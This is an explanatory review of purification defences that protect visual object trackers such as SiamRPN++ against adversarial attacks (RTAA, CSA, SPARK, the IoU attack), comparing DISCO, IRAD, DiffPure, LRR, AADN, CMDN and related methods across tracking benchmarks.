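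Chen and colleagues adapted DISCO to tracking by using it to clean each frame. Under the four attacks, it brings precision to between 78.6% and 86.3% on OTB100 and between 75.9% and 77.7% on UAV123, close to the 79.5% that the tracker reaches on UAV123 without attack or defence. The improvement is larger for the lighter MobileNetV2 version of SiamRPN++, whose precision on UAV123 under SPARK rises from 22.5% to 75.3%.

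On the harder VOT2019 benchmark, DISCO brings the ResNet-50 tracker's EAO to between 0.190 and 0.248, compared with 0.277 on clean video without a defence. The IoU attack and CSA still do considerable damage.

On OTB100, DISCO's mean is only 2.4 points higher than that of resizing to 0.4. Nearly all the advantage comes from RTAA, where DISCO is 9.0 points ahead. The two are almost level on CSA, and DISCO is slightly behind on SPARK. Chen and colleagues didn't test resizing on UAV123 or VOT2019, so it's unclear whether the gap is as small there. Their own defence, LRR, has a mean of 87.7%. They attribute its advantage over DISCO to its use of earlier frames, which DISCO ignores.

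Ho and Vasconcelos list adversarial patches among the attacks against which they had not tested DISCO.

### IRAD: choosing where to sample

IRAD uses a continuous representation of the image, as DISCO does, but also learns where to sample it. A small network called SampleNet predicts a shift for every pixel, and the new image takes its colours from the shifted positions. Cao and colleagues train the continuous representation first, then freeze it and train SampleNet to make the output as close as possible to the clean image.

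The shifts help only if the network learns them. On CIFAR-10, the continuous description alone gives 84.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and adding SampleNet raises this to 89.7%. Random shifts of up to 1.5 pixels reduce accuracy to 77.9%, and a fixed shift of 1.5 pixels reduces it to 47.6%.

Cao and colleagues also compared several ways of training the continuous description. Accuracy under attack stayed below 1% when they trained it to copy clean pictures, increase their resolution or fill in missing parts. Accuracy rose to 24.4% when they trained it to remove random noise, and to 76.7% when they trained it to remove PGD perturbations. A continuous description therefore doesn't protect a model by itself, because a network trained only to reproduce its input faithfully will also reproduce the perturbation.

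Cao and colleagues tested IRAD on classifiers, not trackers, so its lead of about four points over DISCO on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to video.

### DiffPure: drowning the perturbation in noise

DiffPure, introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), first makes the image worse. It adds random noise, then removes it with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noisy pictures into clean ones step by step. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, give the first stage as

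x(t) = √ᾱ(t) · x + √(1 − ᾱ(t)) · n,

where x is the attacked image, n is random noise, and ᾱ(t) falls from 1 towards 0 as the time t increases. When ᾱ(t) is 0.9, the image keeps 95% of its contrast and receives noise with a typical size of about 40 brightness levels. A perturbation of 8 levels is then much weaker than the noise around it, while the outline of a car or person is still recognisable. The diffusion model fills in plausible detail and has little reason to restore the perturbation.

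Pei and colleagues point out that too little noise leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the content. Their method adds strong noise to the areas that most influence the classifier and weak noise elsewhere.

On SiamRPN++, DiffPure nearly cancels the effect of CSA but does little against RTAA. With 50 steps, precision on OTB100 is 84.3% under CSA and 54.2% under RTAA. A single step does almost as well, at 83.5% and 52.3%. Shrinking the image to 0.8 of its size gives similar results, with 80.3% under CSA and 56.7% under RTAA. Chen and colleagues did not test DiffPure's default of 100 steps, because even 50 are far too slow for live video.

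The weak result against RTAA is surprising, given how well DiffPure protects classifiers. The noise may have been too faint for RTAA's perturbation, but the tests varied only the number of steps, so they can't confirm this. They are also too limited to rule out diffusion as a defence for trackers. *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models* (2025) presents DiffDf, a diffusion defence designed for tracking.

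### RTAA's own defence: subtracting the estimated perturbation

Jia and colleagues published a defence together with the RTAA attack in 2020. It runs the attack backwards, computing the gradient of the same loss L but moving the pixels the other way:

x ← x − clip(β · ∂L/∂x).

The constant β sets the size of the correction, and the clip function limits how far any value can move in one step. The total budget is 5 levels, half that of the attack. Before working on a new frame, the defence subtracts part of the correction it made to the previous frame. Unlike RTAA, it keeps the relative sizes of the gradient values, because using only their signs gave worse results.

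Like the attack, the defence treats the tracker's last reported box as correct, so each correction strengthens the match near that box. This helps if the box was right, but it could hold the tracker in the wrong place if the tracker has drifted or the target is moving quickly.

Jia and colleagues found that the defence helped against every attack they tried. When Chen and colleagues reran it, it helped against RTAA but made tracking worse in most other cases. Both groups used SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50, and the table shows the tracker's scores with and without the defence.

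| Test | Jia and colleagues (2024) | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, VOT2019 EAO | 0.287 → 0.294 | 0.277 → 0.197 |
| RTAA, VOT2019 EAO | 0.093 → 0.192 | 0.080 → 0.155 |
| RTAA, OTB100 precision | 3.3% → 53.5% | 32.7% → 76.5% |
| CSA, OTB100 precision | 48.9% → 58.8% | 47.2% → 31.6% |
| SPARK, OTB100 precision | 57.5% → 75.2% | 69.8% → 60.6% |
| IoU attack, OTB100 precision | 64.4% → 72.4% | 75.9% → 56.1% |

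The disagreement extends to clean video from other benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found that precision fell from 91.4% to 72.0% on OTB100 and from 79.5% to 65.2% on UAV123. Jia and colleagues report slight gains on clean video for all five trackers in their 2024 study. In their detailed results for three years of the VOT challenge, EAO rose in 14 of the 15 combinations of tracker and year. The exception was SiamRPN++ on VOT2018, with a negligible drop from 0.415 to 0.413. In the 2020 paper, EAO fell further for DaSiamRPN on VOT2016, from 0.439 to 0.418, although the abstract mentions only gains.

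Differences in the attacks can't explain the gap. CSA did almost the same damage in both sets of tests, yet the defence then added 9.9 points in one and removed 15.6 in the other. The gap also appears on clean video, where there is no attack.

The defence's settings are a more likely cause. Jia and colleagues chose the constants by hand, using different values for different attacks, and list having to set them separately for each tracker as a limitation. Chen and colleagues took both the attack code for DaSiamRPN and the defence from the official repository. If the defence's settings were also chosen for DaSiamRPN, the corrections may have been badly scaled for SiamRPN++.

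The rerun supports this, because the defended tracker did better under RTAA than on clean video (76.5% versus 72.0% on OTB100, and 71.8% versus 65.2% on UAV123). The correction seems to have roughly cancelled the RTAA perturbation, but on clean video it disturbed the image.

The gains on clean video are harder to explain. Jia and colleagues suggest that the defence removes natural noise from the camera sensor and image processing. In their VOT2019 test, SiamRPN++'s boxes fitted the target about as well with the defence as without it (accuracy 0.596 against 0.594), but the tracker lost the target less often (robustness 0.426 against 0.467, where lower is better). Less noise could have that effect, but so could a correction that favours the last reported position and discourages sudden jumps to a lookalike. Testing the defence on video with known amounts of noise would help tell these explanations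 apart, but neither group tried it.

The rerun is probably the better guide to how well the defence would protect a drone without retuning. An operator can adjust the constants to the tracker in advance, but not to an unknown attack, and can't know when there is no attack.

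## How does resampling a frame remove a perturbation?

Resampling computes the colour of each new pixel from several old pixels, at a slightly shifted position. As with resizing, this cancels part of an attacker's fine pattern but also blurs real detail. Cao and colleagues compare resampling to capturing the scene again. The scene is unchanged, but the new pixels do not line up with the old ones.

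LRR (language-driven resamplable continuous representation), a tracker defence by Chen and colleagues, learns how to resample each frame. Its first part, STIR, rebuilds the search region from neighbouring pixels in up to five frames. The second part uses a word for the target, such as "car", to shift the positions at which STIR computes colours. LRR recovers most of the accuracy that SiamRPN++ loses to the four standard attacks, but the shifts and the word contribute only a small part of this recovery.

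### STIR: a colour for every position and time

STIR (spatial-temporal implicit representation) extends DISCO's continuous description of an image to a short stretch of video, so it can also predict colours between frames. In its simplest form, the predicted colour is

V(p) = Σ ω_q · f(z_q, dist(p, q)).

Here p = (x, y, τ) is the requested position and time, and the sum runs over the pixels q around p in the current and earlier frames. An encoder network computes a list of features, z_q, for each pixel q. A small network, f, uses those features and the distance from q to p to predict the colour at p. The sum weights each prediction by ω_q, which is larger for pixels nearer p.

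With K by K neighbouring positions in each of N frames, this takes NK² predictions for every pixel. Chen and colleagues reduce the number by handling space and time separately:

(c₁, …, c_N) = Σ ω_q · f_space(z_q, dist(p, q))

V(p) = Σ ω_i · f_time(c_i, |τ − τ_i|).

The first line covers only the K² neighbouring positions, because z_q now holds the features from all N frames at position q, and one prediction gives a colour for each frame. The second line combines those N colours into one. The number of predictions per pixel falls from order NK² to order K² + N, or from 45 to 14 with a 3 by 3 neighbourhood and five frames. Total computation falls by somewhat less, since each spatial prediction has to process features from all the frames at once.

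STIR uses only the current and past frames, so it doesn't have to wait for later ones. The past frames are usually attacked too, leaving STIR without a clean frame to copy from.

### One pixel by hand

Suppose an attacker adds a chequerboard of +8 and −8 to a grey surface with a true brightness of 100, so the pixel in column 10, row 20 now has a brightness of 108. LRR then shifts the sampling position a quarter of a pixel to the right and a quarter down, to (10.25, 20.25). To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only the four nearest pixels and assumes that f_space returns each pixel's own brightness.

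| Pixel (column, row) | Brightness under attack | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 20) | 108 | 0.5625 | 60.75 |
| (11, 20) | 92 | 0.1875 | 17.25 |
| (10, 21) | 92 | 0.1875 | 17.25 |
| (11, 21) | 108 | 0.0625 | 6.75 |
| Total | | 1 | 102 |

The error has fallen from 8 levels to 2. A shift of half a pixel in both directions would give all four pixels a weight of 0.25 and remove the error completely, but it would also blur real detail the most. Without a shift, this simplified version would return 108. The trained network can correct a colour even without a shift, because it has learned from many examples what perturbations look like.

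Averaging over time can remove the remaining error. If the same calculation gives 99, 101, 98 and 100 in the four earlier frames, the equally weighted average of all five values is exactly 100.

This works because the surface stays the same. But if the target moves within the search region, an older frame may show road where the current one shows a car, and averaging the two would smear the car. STIR's formulas contain no step that follows motion, so the network must learn when older colours are useful. The search region moves with the target, which should help as long as tracking goes well.

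### When the perturbation carries over

Averaging over frames removes only errors that differ between frames. If the attacker keeps most of the old perturbation, the five values might be 101.6, 101.7, 101.8, 101.9 and 102. Their average is 101.8, hardly better than the current frame alone.

More generally, suppose the errors in N frames have a typical size s, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging then leaves a typical error of

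s · √((1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N).

With five unrelated errors (ρ = 0), 45% of the original error remains. With ρ = 0.9, 96% remains.

SPARK and RTAA both reuse old perturbations, so extra frames should help less against them. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of extra frames in LRR by training STIR with one to five frames and running it without the shifts. The table shows the precision of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50 on OTB100.

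| Attack | STIR, one frame | STIR, five frames | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTAA | 84.9% | 85.9% | 1.0 |
| SPARK | 85.5% | 87.7% | 2.2 |
| CSA | 82.6% | 85.9% | 3.3 |
| IoU attack | 78.7% | 84.0% | 5.3 |

The extra frames help least against RTAA and SPARK, and the attacks rank in the same order on VOT2019. But the extra frames help most against the IoU attack, which also carries its perturbation forward.

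One possible reason is that the attacks add their noise at different stages. RTAA and SPARK alter the search region after the tracker has cropped it, so an old perturbation stays in the same place in the next crop. The IoU attack alters the full frame, so old noise lands on different pixels of the crop when the crop moves with the target. That would make the noise easier to average out. The IoU attack also left the most room for improvement, since single-frame STIR did worst against it. Chen and colleagues didn't measure how similar the perturbations were between frames, so the data can't separate these explanations.

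### Shifts guided by a word

For tracking to work, the rebuilt target must still match the template. Chen and colleagues decided against ensuring this by making the deep features of the rebuilt frame resemble those of the template, because such features don't correspond exactly to what an object is and attacks can distort them too.

LRR instead uses a word, chosen with CLIP, a network that gives matching pictures and texts similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. CLIP computes an embedding of the template and compares it with the embeddings of possible object names. If the template shows a van and the list of names contains "car", "person" and "boat", the closest match would probably be "car". LRR keeps the embedding of the closest name and discards the embedding of the picture. Users can change the list to suit the application.

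A second network, LResampleNet, receives this word embedding together with the encoder's features for every pixel in the current search region. For each pixel it predicts three numbers: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift and a shift in time. STIR then computes the pixel's new colour at the shifted position:

new colour at p = V(p + Δp).

Using a word makes this step less sensitive to small changes in the template. A perturbation that slightly alters CLIP's numbers has no effect unless it changes which name ranks first, in which case LRR receives the wrong word for the whole video. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on the frames being tracked, not on the template, so their results don't show how well the choice of word would withstand an attack.

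The word also doesn't distinguish the target from similar objects. If a drone follows one car among several, "car" describes all of them, so the tracker still has to tell them apart by comparing their features with the template.

### Training on a weak attack

Chen and colleagues built each training example from five consecutive video frames and a template cropped from another frame of the same video. They took videos from ImageNet-VID and YouTube-BoundingBoxes, and imitated video by moving still photographs from ImageNet-DET at random. They attacked the frames with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, using the weights of SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. This gave about 490,000 pairs of attacked sequences and templates for training, plus 20,000 for validation.

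The networks learned to reduce the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the rebuilt colours and the clean ones. If two pixel values should be 100 and 150 but come out as 103 and 149, the loss is (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. Chen and colleagues trained STIR and LResampleNet separately because training them together rarely gave good results for both.

This loss does not reward the network for keeping the target recognisable as a car or a person. The word can only help LResampleNet choose shifts that bring the colours closer to those of the clean frame. Chen and colleagues considered adding a loss to match the rebuilt frame's features to the template's, but saw no clear benefit.

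Although LRR was trained on FGSM, which is much weaker than the attacks used for testing, it also works against RTAA, CSA, SPARK and the IoU attack, none of which were used in its training. Chen and colleagues also tried adversarial fine-tuning with FGSM, but it transferred far less well.

### Accuracy under attack

The table compares LRR with DISCO and with no defence, again for SiamRPN++ with ResNet-50. The first column also gives the undefended tracker's score on clean video.

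| Test | Defence | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV123 precision (clean: 79.5%) | None | 41.2% | 70.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| | DISCO | 76.8% | 75.9% | 77.7% | 76.0% |
| | LRR | 77.7% | 78.6% | 81.8% | 79.3% |
| OTB100 precision (clean: 91.4%) | None | 32.7% | 75.9% | 47.2% | 69.8% |
| | DISCO | 86.3% | 78.6% | 83.6% | 85.7% |
| | LRR | 86.9% | 85.3% | 89.4% | 89.3% |
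| VOT2019 EAO (clean: 0.277) | None | 0.080 | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| | DISCO | 0.244 | 0.190 | 0.204 | 0.248 |
| | LRR | 0.255 | 0.217 | 0.237 | 0.269 |

On UAV123, LRR brings precision to within two points of the clean score under every attack. It also beats DISCO in all twelve comparisons, though by less than a point under RTAA on both UAV123 and OTB100. The largest remaining loss is on VOT2019, where the IoU attack still lowers the tracker's EAO by about a fifth.

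The paper's introduction gives an EAO of 0.283 under SPARK and describes this as better than the result on clean video. Its tables consistently give 0.269, which is below the clean score of 0.277. The table value is safer to use.

The abstract reports a relative improvement of around 90% on UAV123, which matches the average of eight gains from four attacks on two versions of SiamRPN++. One gain, far larger than the rest, raises this average. Under SPARK, the MobileNetV2 version rises from 22.5% to 79.0%, a relative gain of 251%. Without that case, the average improvement is 67%.

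Chen and colleagues describe accuracy under attack on UAV123 as "close to" clean accuracy in their paper, but as even higher than clean accuracy in the abstract on one conference listing. The paper's wording fits the data better. Averaged over the four attacks, precision with LRR is 79.4% for ResNet-50 and 77.5% for MobileNetV2, compared with 79.5% and 80.3% for the undefended trackers on clean video.

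CSA is the only attack under which the defended ResNet-50 tracker scores higher on UAV123 than the undefended tracker does on clean video. Its score under CSA is also slightly higher than its score without an attack. This may be because LRR was trained to turn attacked frames into clean ones, which leaves it less suited to frames that are already clean. CSA's perturbation also falls mostly on the target, so it might help a network that has learned to recognise perturbations locate the target. Either effect would raise the score under CSA above what the picture quality alone would justify.

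### Other videos and a transformer tracker

Chen and colleagues also ran LRR on LaSOT, both versions of NFS, and TrackingNet, a varied set of 511 test videos. Each cell shows the ResNet-50 tracker's percentage precision under attack, first without LRR and then with it.

| Dataset | Clean, no defence | RTAA | IoU attack | CSA | SPARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaSOT | 48.8 | 20.5 → 46.3 | 39.6 → 46.5 | 17.5 → 45.3 | 19.6 → 48.5 |
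| NFS, 30 frames per second | 59.9 | 22.4 → 56.5 | 42.0 → 55.5 | 19.6 → 58.0 | 40.5 → 59.3 |
| NFS, 240 frames per second | 71.2 | 37.4 → 69.6 | 65.3 → 67.8 | 33.5 → 70.5 | 16.2 → 70.6 |
| TrackingNet | 69.4 | 13.9 → 65.7 | 61.9 → 65.9 | 39.7 → 66.5 | 29.6 → 55.1 |

In 15 of the 16 cases, LRR brings precision to within five points of the clean score. The exception is SPARK on TrackingNet, where a gap of 14 points remains. The MobileNetV2 tracker also has a gap there, with 54.1% under SPARK against 63.6% on clean video. Chen and colleagues don't explain these gaps, which are odd given how well LRR works against the same attack on the other datasets.

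The NFS results suggest that LRR benefits from a high frame rate. The average gap to the clean score is 2.6 points at 30 frames per second and 1.6 points at 240. At the higher rate, neighbouring frames look more alike, so STIR can combine them with less risk of smearing. Tracking is also easier at 240 frames per second, which could explain some of the difference.

LRR also transferred to ToMP-50, a transformer tracker from 2022. RTAA lowered its precision on UAV123 from 88.2% to 58.5%, and LRR raised it to 88.0%. On OTB100, precision fell from 90.1% to 61.8% and recovered to 90.0%. On VOT2019, EAO fell from 0.556 to 0.337 and recovered to 0.552.

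These are LRR's most complete recoveries, but they were measured against a single attack that was relatively weak against ToMP-50. RTAA lowered precision on OTB100 by about 28 points for ToMP-50 and almost 59 points for SiamRPN++. Chen and colleagues don't describe how they adapted RTAA to ToMP-50, and an attack designed for that tracker might do more damage.

### What each part adds

Chen and colleagues tested LRR with some of its parts removed. The table gives the ResNet-50 tracker's average score over the four attacks. A dash means they didn't report that test.

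| Defence | OTB100 precision | UAV123 precision | VOT2019 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 49.8% | 0.100 |
| DISCO | 83.6% | 76.6% | 0.222 |
| STIR, one frame | 82.9% | – | 0.220 |
| STIR, five frames | 85.9% | 78.2% | 0.234 |
| STIR, five frames, with shifts but no word | 86.1% | 78.4% | 0.236 |
| Full LRR | 87.7% | 79.4% | 0.245 |

Most of STIR's benefit comes from rebuilding a single frame. With one frame, STIR performs about as well as DISCO, as expected, since the two methods are then very similar. On OTB100, one-frame STIR scores less than two points higher than resizing the image to 0.4 of its size and back. Using five frames adds three points.

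Learned shifts without the word add only 0.2 points on either set of videos. In the corresponding test on still images, the learned shifts in Cao and colleagues' IRAD added about five points. STIR may leave less for the shifts to correct, since it already brings the tracker close to its clean score. LRR therefore removes perturbations mainly by predicting each pixel's colour from its surroundings, and moving the sampling positions helps only slightly.

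*PuriDefense* (2024), a defence for image classifiers, rebuilds each pixel from the features of a small patch, as DISCO does, but drops the inputs that DISCO uses to compute colours at other resolutions. It still removes perturbations, so the ability to sample between pixels is not essential to the approach.

Adding the word to the shifts raises average precision by 1.7 points on OTB100 and 0.9 on UAV123. The gain varies with the attack. For the ResNet-50 tracker on OTB100, it is 3.4 points under CSA, 1.5 under SPARK and less than one point under RTAA and the IoU attack. On UAV123 it ranges from 0.2 to 2.0 points.

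These gains are small but consistent. Across both versions of SiamRPN++, three datasets and four attacks, the resampling network with the word scored higher in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was the IoU attack on VOT2019 with ResNet-50, where EAO was 0.217 with the word and 0.219 without it. But the comparisons all involve the same two kinds of resampling network, so they aren't 24 independent tests. If one network happened to train better than the other, it would probably score higher in almost every comparison.

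Chen and colleagues show individual frames in which the word makes a much bigger difference. In one, the predicted box overlaps the true one by 57.9% without the word and by 90.9% with it. They argue that the word-guided shifts highlight the target in the rebuilt frame. The averages suggest that such large improvements are rare. The paper doesn't test LRR with a wrong word, such as "boat" for a car, which would show more directly whether the word's meaning is what helps.

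The paper's text also overstates the value of the shifts. It describes both versions of LRR, with and without the word, as better than STIR and DISCO on all datasets and attacks. In its table, however, the version without the word scored lower than DISCO under RTAA on OTB100 (86.1% against 86.3%) and lower than STIR alone under SPARK on VOT2019 (an EAO of 0.254 against 0.256).

### After LRR

Several of LRR's researchers also worked on *ResampleTrack* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a defence based on resampling alone. The group found that even simple resampling made trackers more robust, then trained a network to predict a shift for every pixel of each new frame. They tested this defence against six tracking attacks.

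Most newer defences for trackers have moved away from continuous representations. DiffDf, the diffusion defence from *Towards Effective and Efficient Adversarial Defense with Diffusion Models*, allows an unusually close comparison with LRR because both papers tested SiamRPN++ on OTB100 under CSA and started from similar scores. When CSA altered the search region, DiffDf raised precision from 48.6% to 85.7%, while LRR raised it from 47.2% to 89.4%. LRR's result is more impressive because, unlike DiffDf, it was not trained on CSA perturbations.

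DiffDf was also tested against an attack on the template, for which Chen and colleagues' paper has no LRR results. When CSA altered only the template, DiffDf raised precision from 71.5% to 87.1%. On VOT2018, the same attack lowered SiamRPN++'s EAO from 0.374 to 0.123. DiffDf raised it to 0.341, compared with 0.195 for a Gaussian blur and 0.182 for a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. The comparison included no other defences.

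*Towards adversarial defense with multi-stage information fusion for visual tracking* (Gao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) returns to more traditional image processing. Its defence combines three ways of cleaning a frame: restoring features after splitting the image into coarse and fine detail, filtering out fine detail, and averaging patches that look alike even if they are far apart. It then adjusts the weight of each result to balance noise removal against the loss of real detail. Like STIR, the third method looks for other pixels that should have the same colour, but STIR looks nearby and in earlier frames.

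*Semantic Feature Purification for Adversarially-Aware RGB-T Tracking* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses language, but for trackers that combine ordinary video with a thermal camera. The system uses language and the images to estimate how reliable each camera's features are, then gives more weight to the more reliable ones. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that on clean video when the perturbation changes pixel values by one or four levels out of 255. These changes are smaller than the ten levels that Chen and colleagues allowed RTAA, so the result doesn't show that language helps more here than in LRR.

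*LINR* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adds a continuous representation, specifically a local implicit one, to a tracker to help it separate the target from a cluttered background and similar objects. The module was designed to improve tracking on ordinary video, not as a defence. Several attacks also exploit confusion with similar objects, so it would be worth testing whether such a module makes a tracker harder to attack.

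## How are reconstruction networks trained to protect a tracker?

Training adjusts a reconstruction network's weights to reduce the difference between its output and a reference. DISCO and LRR use the colours of the clean frame as their reference, but a rebuilt frame whose colours are nearly right can still mislead a tracker.

Suppose a defence leaves an error of 0.05 in every input of the simplified tracker, which has 1,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01. If the errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel and change the target's score by about 0.02. If they all point in the attacker's direction, they lower the score by 0.5. The average error is the same in both cases, so a loss that compares only colours has the same value for both frames.

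Researchers have therefore used the tracker to help train the reconstruction network, while keeping the tracker's weights fixed. AADN learns to make the tracker output the correct box, whatever the rebuilt frame looks like. CMDN learns to fill in hidden parts of the frame, guided by the tracker's features. A third design compares pixels, features and tracker outputs together. The results below are for non-adaptive attacks, in which the attacker ignores the defence.

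### AADN: matching the correct box

*Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds AADN from networks called U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks an image in several steps to capture its overall content, then enlarges it again, while shortcuts carry fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half. AADN has one U-Net for the search region and another for the template, and a user can install either or both.

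For the search region, the training looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ: max over δ of [ L_cls + L_reg ],

where the tracker computes its outputs from the template z and the cleaned search region D_θ(x + δ). Here x is the clean search region, δ a perturbation within the budget and D_θ the defence. L_cls measures the error in the classification map and L_reg the error in the box's position and size, both compared with human labels. Adversarial fine-tuning solves the same kind of problem by changing the tracker's weights, whereas AADN changes only the weights of the network in front of it.

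Each training step passes the search region through AADN and the tracker twice:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to every colour value, run the result through AADN and the tracker, and compute the loss.
2. Use the gradient to shift every value by a further ε in the direction that increases the loss: δ = noise + ε · sign(∂L/∂x).
3. Run this attacked region through AADN and the tracker, compute the loss again, and adjust AADN's weights to reduce it.

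The published procedure does not clip the sum of the starting noise and the step that follows, so with ε = 2.5 levels out of 255, a pixel value can change by as much as 5 levels. For example, starting noise of +1.5 followed by a step of +2.5 raises the value by 4 levels.

The gradient in step 2 passes through both AADN and the tracker, so each training perturbation targets the latest version of the defence. LRR, by contrast, learned from attacks computed on the tracker alone.

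The table shows SiamRPN++'s scores under attack, first without AADN and then with it. DFA is a feature-level attack that makes the target's features harder to tell apart from the background's.

| Attack | OTB100 success | LaSOT success | VOT2018 EAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no defence | 69.5% | 49.6% | 0.352 |
| CSA on the template | 52.7% → 66.5% | 39.3% → 48.9% | 0.123 → 0.279 |
| CSA on the search region | 34.9% → 56.1% | 18.0% → 35.9% | 0.069 → 0.154 |
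| DFA on the template | 46.7% → 61.2% | 36.9% → 47.7% | 0.139 → 0.288 |
| DFA on the search region | 33.6% → 56.0% | 16.1% → 33.8% | 0.071 → 0.170 |
| IoU attack on the search region | 49.9% → 61.8% | 33.4% → 38.6% | 0.129 → 0.265 |

When CSA alters the template, AADN nearly cancels the effect, except on VOT2018. When CSA or DFA alters the search region, AADN recovers about 60% of the success score lost on OTB100, but only about a third of the EAO lost on VOT2018.

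AADN recovers about the same share of the tracker's lost performance under DFA as under CSA, although its training loss does not compare features. A defence trained only on the tracker's final outputs can therefore give some protection against an attack on earlier layers.

One of the paper's headline figures, a 79% fall in tracking failures on VOT2018 with AADN on the template, is probably too high. The paper appears to have swapped the undefended accuracy and robustness scores for CSA on the template with those for CSA on the search region. A later paper by several of the same researchers lists them the other way round, and with those scores the reduction would be about 62%.

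Wu and colleagues also trained AADN with each half of the loss alone. When CSA altered the search region on OTB100, success was 55.4% with only the classification loss, 53.9% with only the box loss and 56.1% with both. Adding the box loss to the classification loss therefore raised success by less than a percentage point, and the same was true when CSA altered the template or both inputs.

Jia and colleagues published a defence for trackers alongside RTAA in 2020, before AADN, although the AADN paper describes its own work as the first specifically on adversarial defence for tracking. The earlier method computes a new correction for every frame, whereas AADN learns how to correct frames during training and so needs only one pass per frame.

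### CMDN: filling in hidden parts of the picture

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) designed the network in *CMDN* for drone tracking and based it on masked image modelling. In this kind of training, a network has to fill in hidden patches of an image. It can't copy them, so it has to learn how the parts of a scene usually fit together.

Reconstructing hidden patches suits a defence, because a network that copied its input would copy the perturbation too. But a single random mask leaves part of the image unchanged. Two complementary masks cover the whole image, because each hides exactly what the other leaves visible.

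Suppose an image is divided into 100 numbered patches. The network predicts the even-numbered patches when only the odd-numbered ones are visible, and vice versa. Joining the two sets of predictions gives a complete image in which no patch is copied from the attacked image. The visible patches still contain part of the perturbation, so the network also has to learn to ignore it.

CMDN has an encoder that turns the image into features and a decoder that turns those features back into an image. Its training uses the tracker's backbone, the network that extracts features, so that features of both the search region and the template can guide the reconstruction. The training loss has two equally weighted terms.

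Yu and colleagues tested several versions on OTB100, with CSA altering both the template and the search region. Success was 32.4% without a defence, 57.6% with an ordinary masked autoencoder that hid half of the image, and 62.4% with the full CMDN. Halving the weight of one loss term lowered this to 58.2%, and halving the other lowered it to 61.1%.

On UAV123, the full network brings SiamRPN++ under attack close to its clean success of 61.1%. Success rises from 15.4% to 57.5% under CSA on the search region, from 34.3% to 56.4% under Ad2Attack and from 45.9% to 55.2% under the IoU attack. The network is much less effective against Ad2Attack on OTB100, where it raises success from 25.9% to only 45.9%, compared with 69.5% on clean video.

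Yu and colleagues compared CMDN directly with AADN only when CSA attacked both inputs. CMDN scored higher on all three benchmarks, with success of 62.4% versus 55.9% on OTB100 and 56.9% versus 52.5% on UAV123, and an EAO of 0.248 versus 0.140 on VOT2018.

AADN did better in some of the other tests that appear in both papers. Under the IoU attack, AADN's success on OTB100 was 61.8% and CMDN's was 60.3%, while on VOT2018 AADN's EAO was 0.265 and CMDN's was 0.184. When CSA altered only the template, AADN scored 66.5% on OTB100 and CMDN scored 62.8%. Both papers report identical undefended scores for these tests, so the comparison should be fair. CMDN is clearly stronger when CSA alters the search region, but not overall.

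### A reconstruction network with an alarm

In *A Robust UAV Tracking Solution in the Adversarial Environment*, Jia, Li and Yuan (2024) combined a reconstruction network with an anomaly detector, which warns the operator that someone may be attacking the tracker. This Jia is not the one who proposed RTAA. The tracker always receives the reconstructed frame, so it is still protected when the detector misses an attack.

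An attacked frame looks almost the same as a clean one, and the background of a video changes constantly, so the detector needs new examples to compare with each frame. A second U-Net adds an imitation attack to the rebuilt frame. The detector then checks whether the incoming frame is more like the rebuilt frame or the version with the imitation attack.

The detector passes all three images through the first layer of ResNet-50 and uses SSIM to compare the frame's features with those of the other two. In the validation videos, both similarities were above 0.9 for 89% of the clean frames and were often nearly equal, so choosing the higher one would have caused many false alarms. When both exceed 0.9, the detector therefore reports an attack only if the frame's similarity to the attacked version is higher by at least 0.04.

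Three made-up cases show how the rule works:

| Similarity to rebuilt frame | Similarity to attacked version | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.85 | Attack, because the attacked version is closer |
| 0.95 | 0.97 | Normal, because the difference is only 0.02 |
| 0.93 | 0.98 | Attack, because the difference is 0.05 |

The paper reports an average detection rate of 98.9%, but this counts only attacks that lowered the IoU of the tracker's box by at least 10%. The detector caught about 93% of all attacked frames. The higher figure is reasonable if the aim is to catch harmful attacks, since missing a harmless one matters less.

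False alarms are a bigger problem. The detector flagged 4.23% of unattacked frames, which would be more than one false alarm per second at 30 frames per second. An operator would probably need a rule such as sounding the alarm only after several flagged frames in a row, but Jia and colleagues did not test such a rule.

They also tested the system only on the attacks used to train it, Ad2Attack and a stronger version they built. They applied these attacks either to every frame after the first or to half of the frames. The stronger version lowered SiamRPN++'s precision on UAV123 from 79.0% to 30.6%, and the reconstruction network raised it to 75.0%. This large recovery doesn't show how well the reconstruction network or the detector would perform against an unfamiliar attack. The detector may be especially vulnerable, because its attacked version imitates the attacks used in training.

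### Matching pixels, features and outputs

In *A Pluggable Solution For Robust UAV Tracking Against Attacks*, Jia and colleagues kept the U-Net but changed its training to cover feature-level attacks. They call the new design dual-level because it compares both the tracker's intermediate features and its final outputs. It also compares pixels, and the full loss is

L = L_score + 10 · L_drift + 500 · L_feature + 700 · L_pixel.

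Each term compares the rebuilt frame with the clean one:

- **L_score** adds up the differences in target probability over the target area and in background probability over the background area.
- **L_drift** compares the boxes over the target area: |w′h′ − wh| + (x′ − x)² + (y′ − y)², where the primed values come from the rebuilt frame and the others from the clean frame.
- **L_feature** adds up the distances between the two frames' features at several layers of the backbone.
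- **L_pixel** is the distance between the two images themselves.

The symbols x, y, w and h are the four numbers in the tracker's regression map. The size part of L_drift compares only the product of w and h, so it can't detect errors that leave the product unchanged. For example, it treats w = 2 and h = 3 the same as w = 1 and h = 6.

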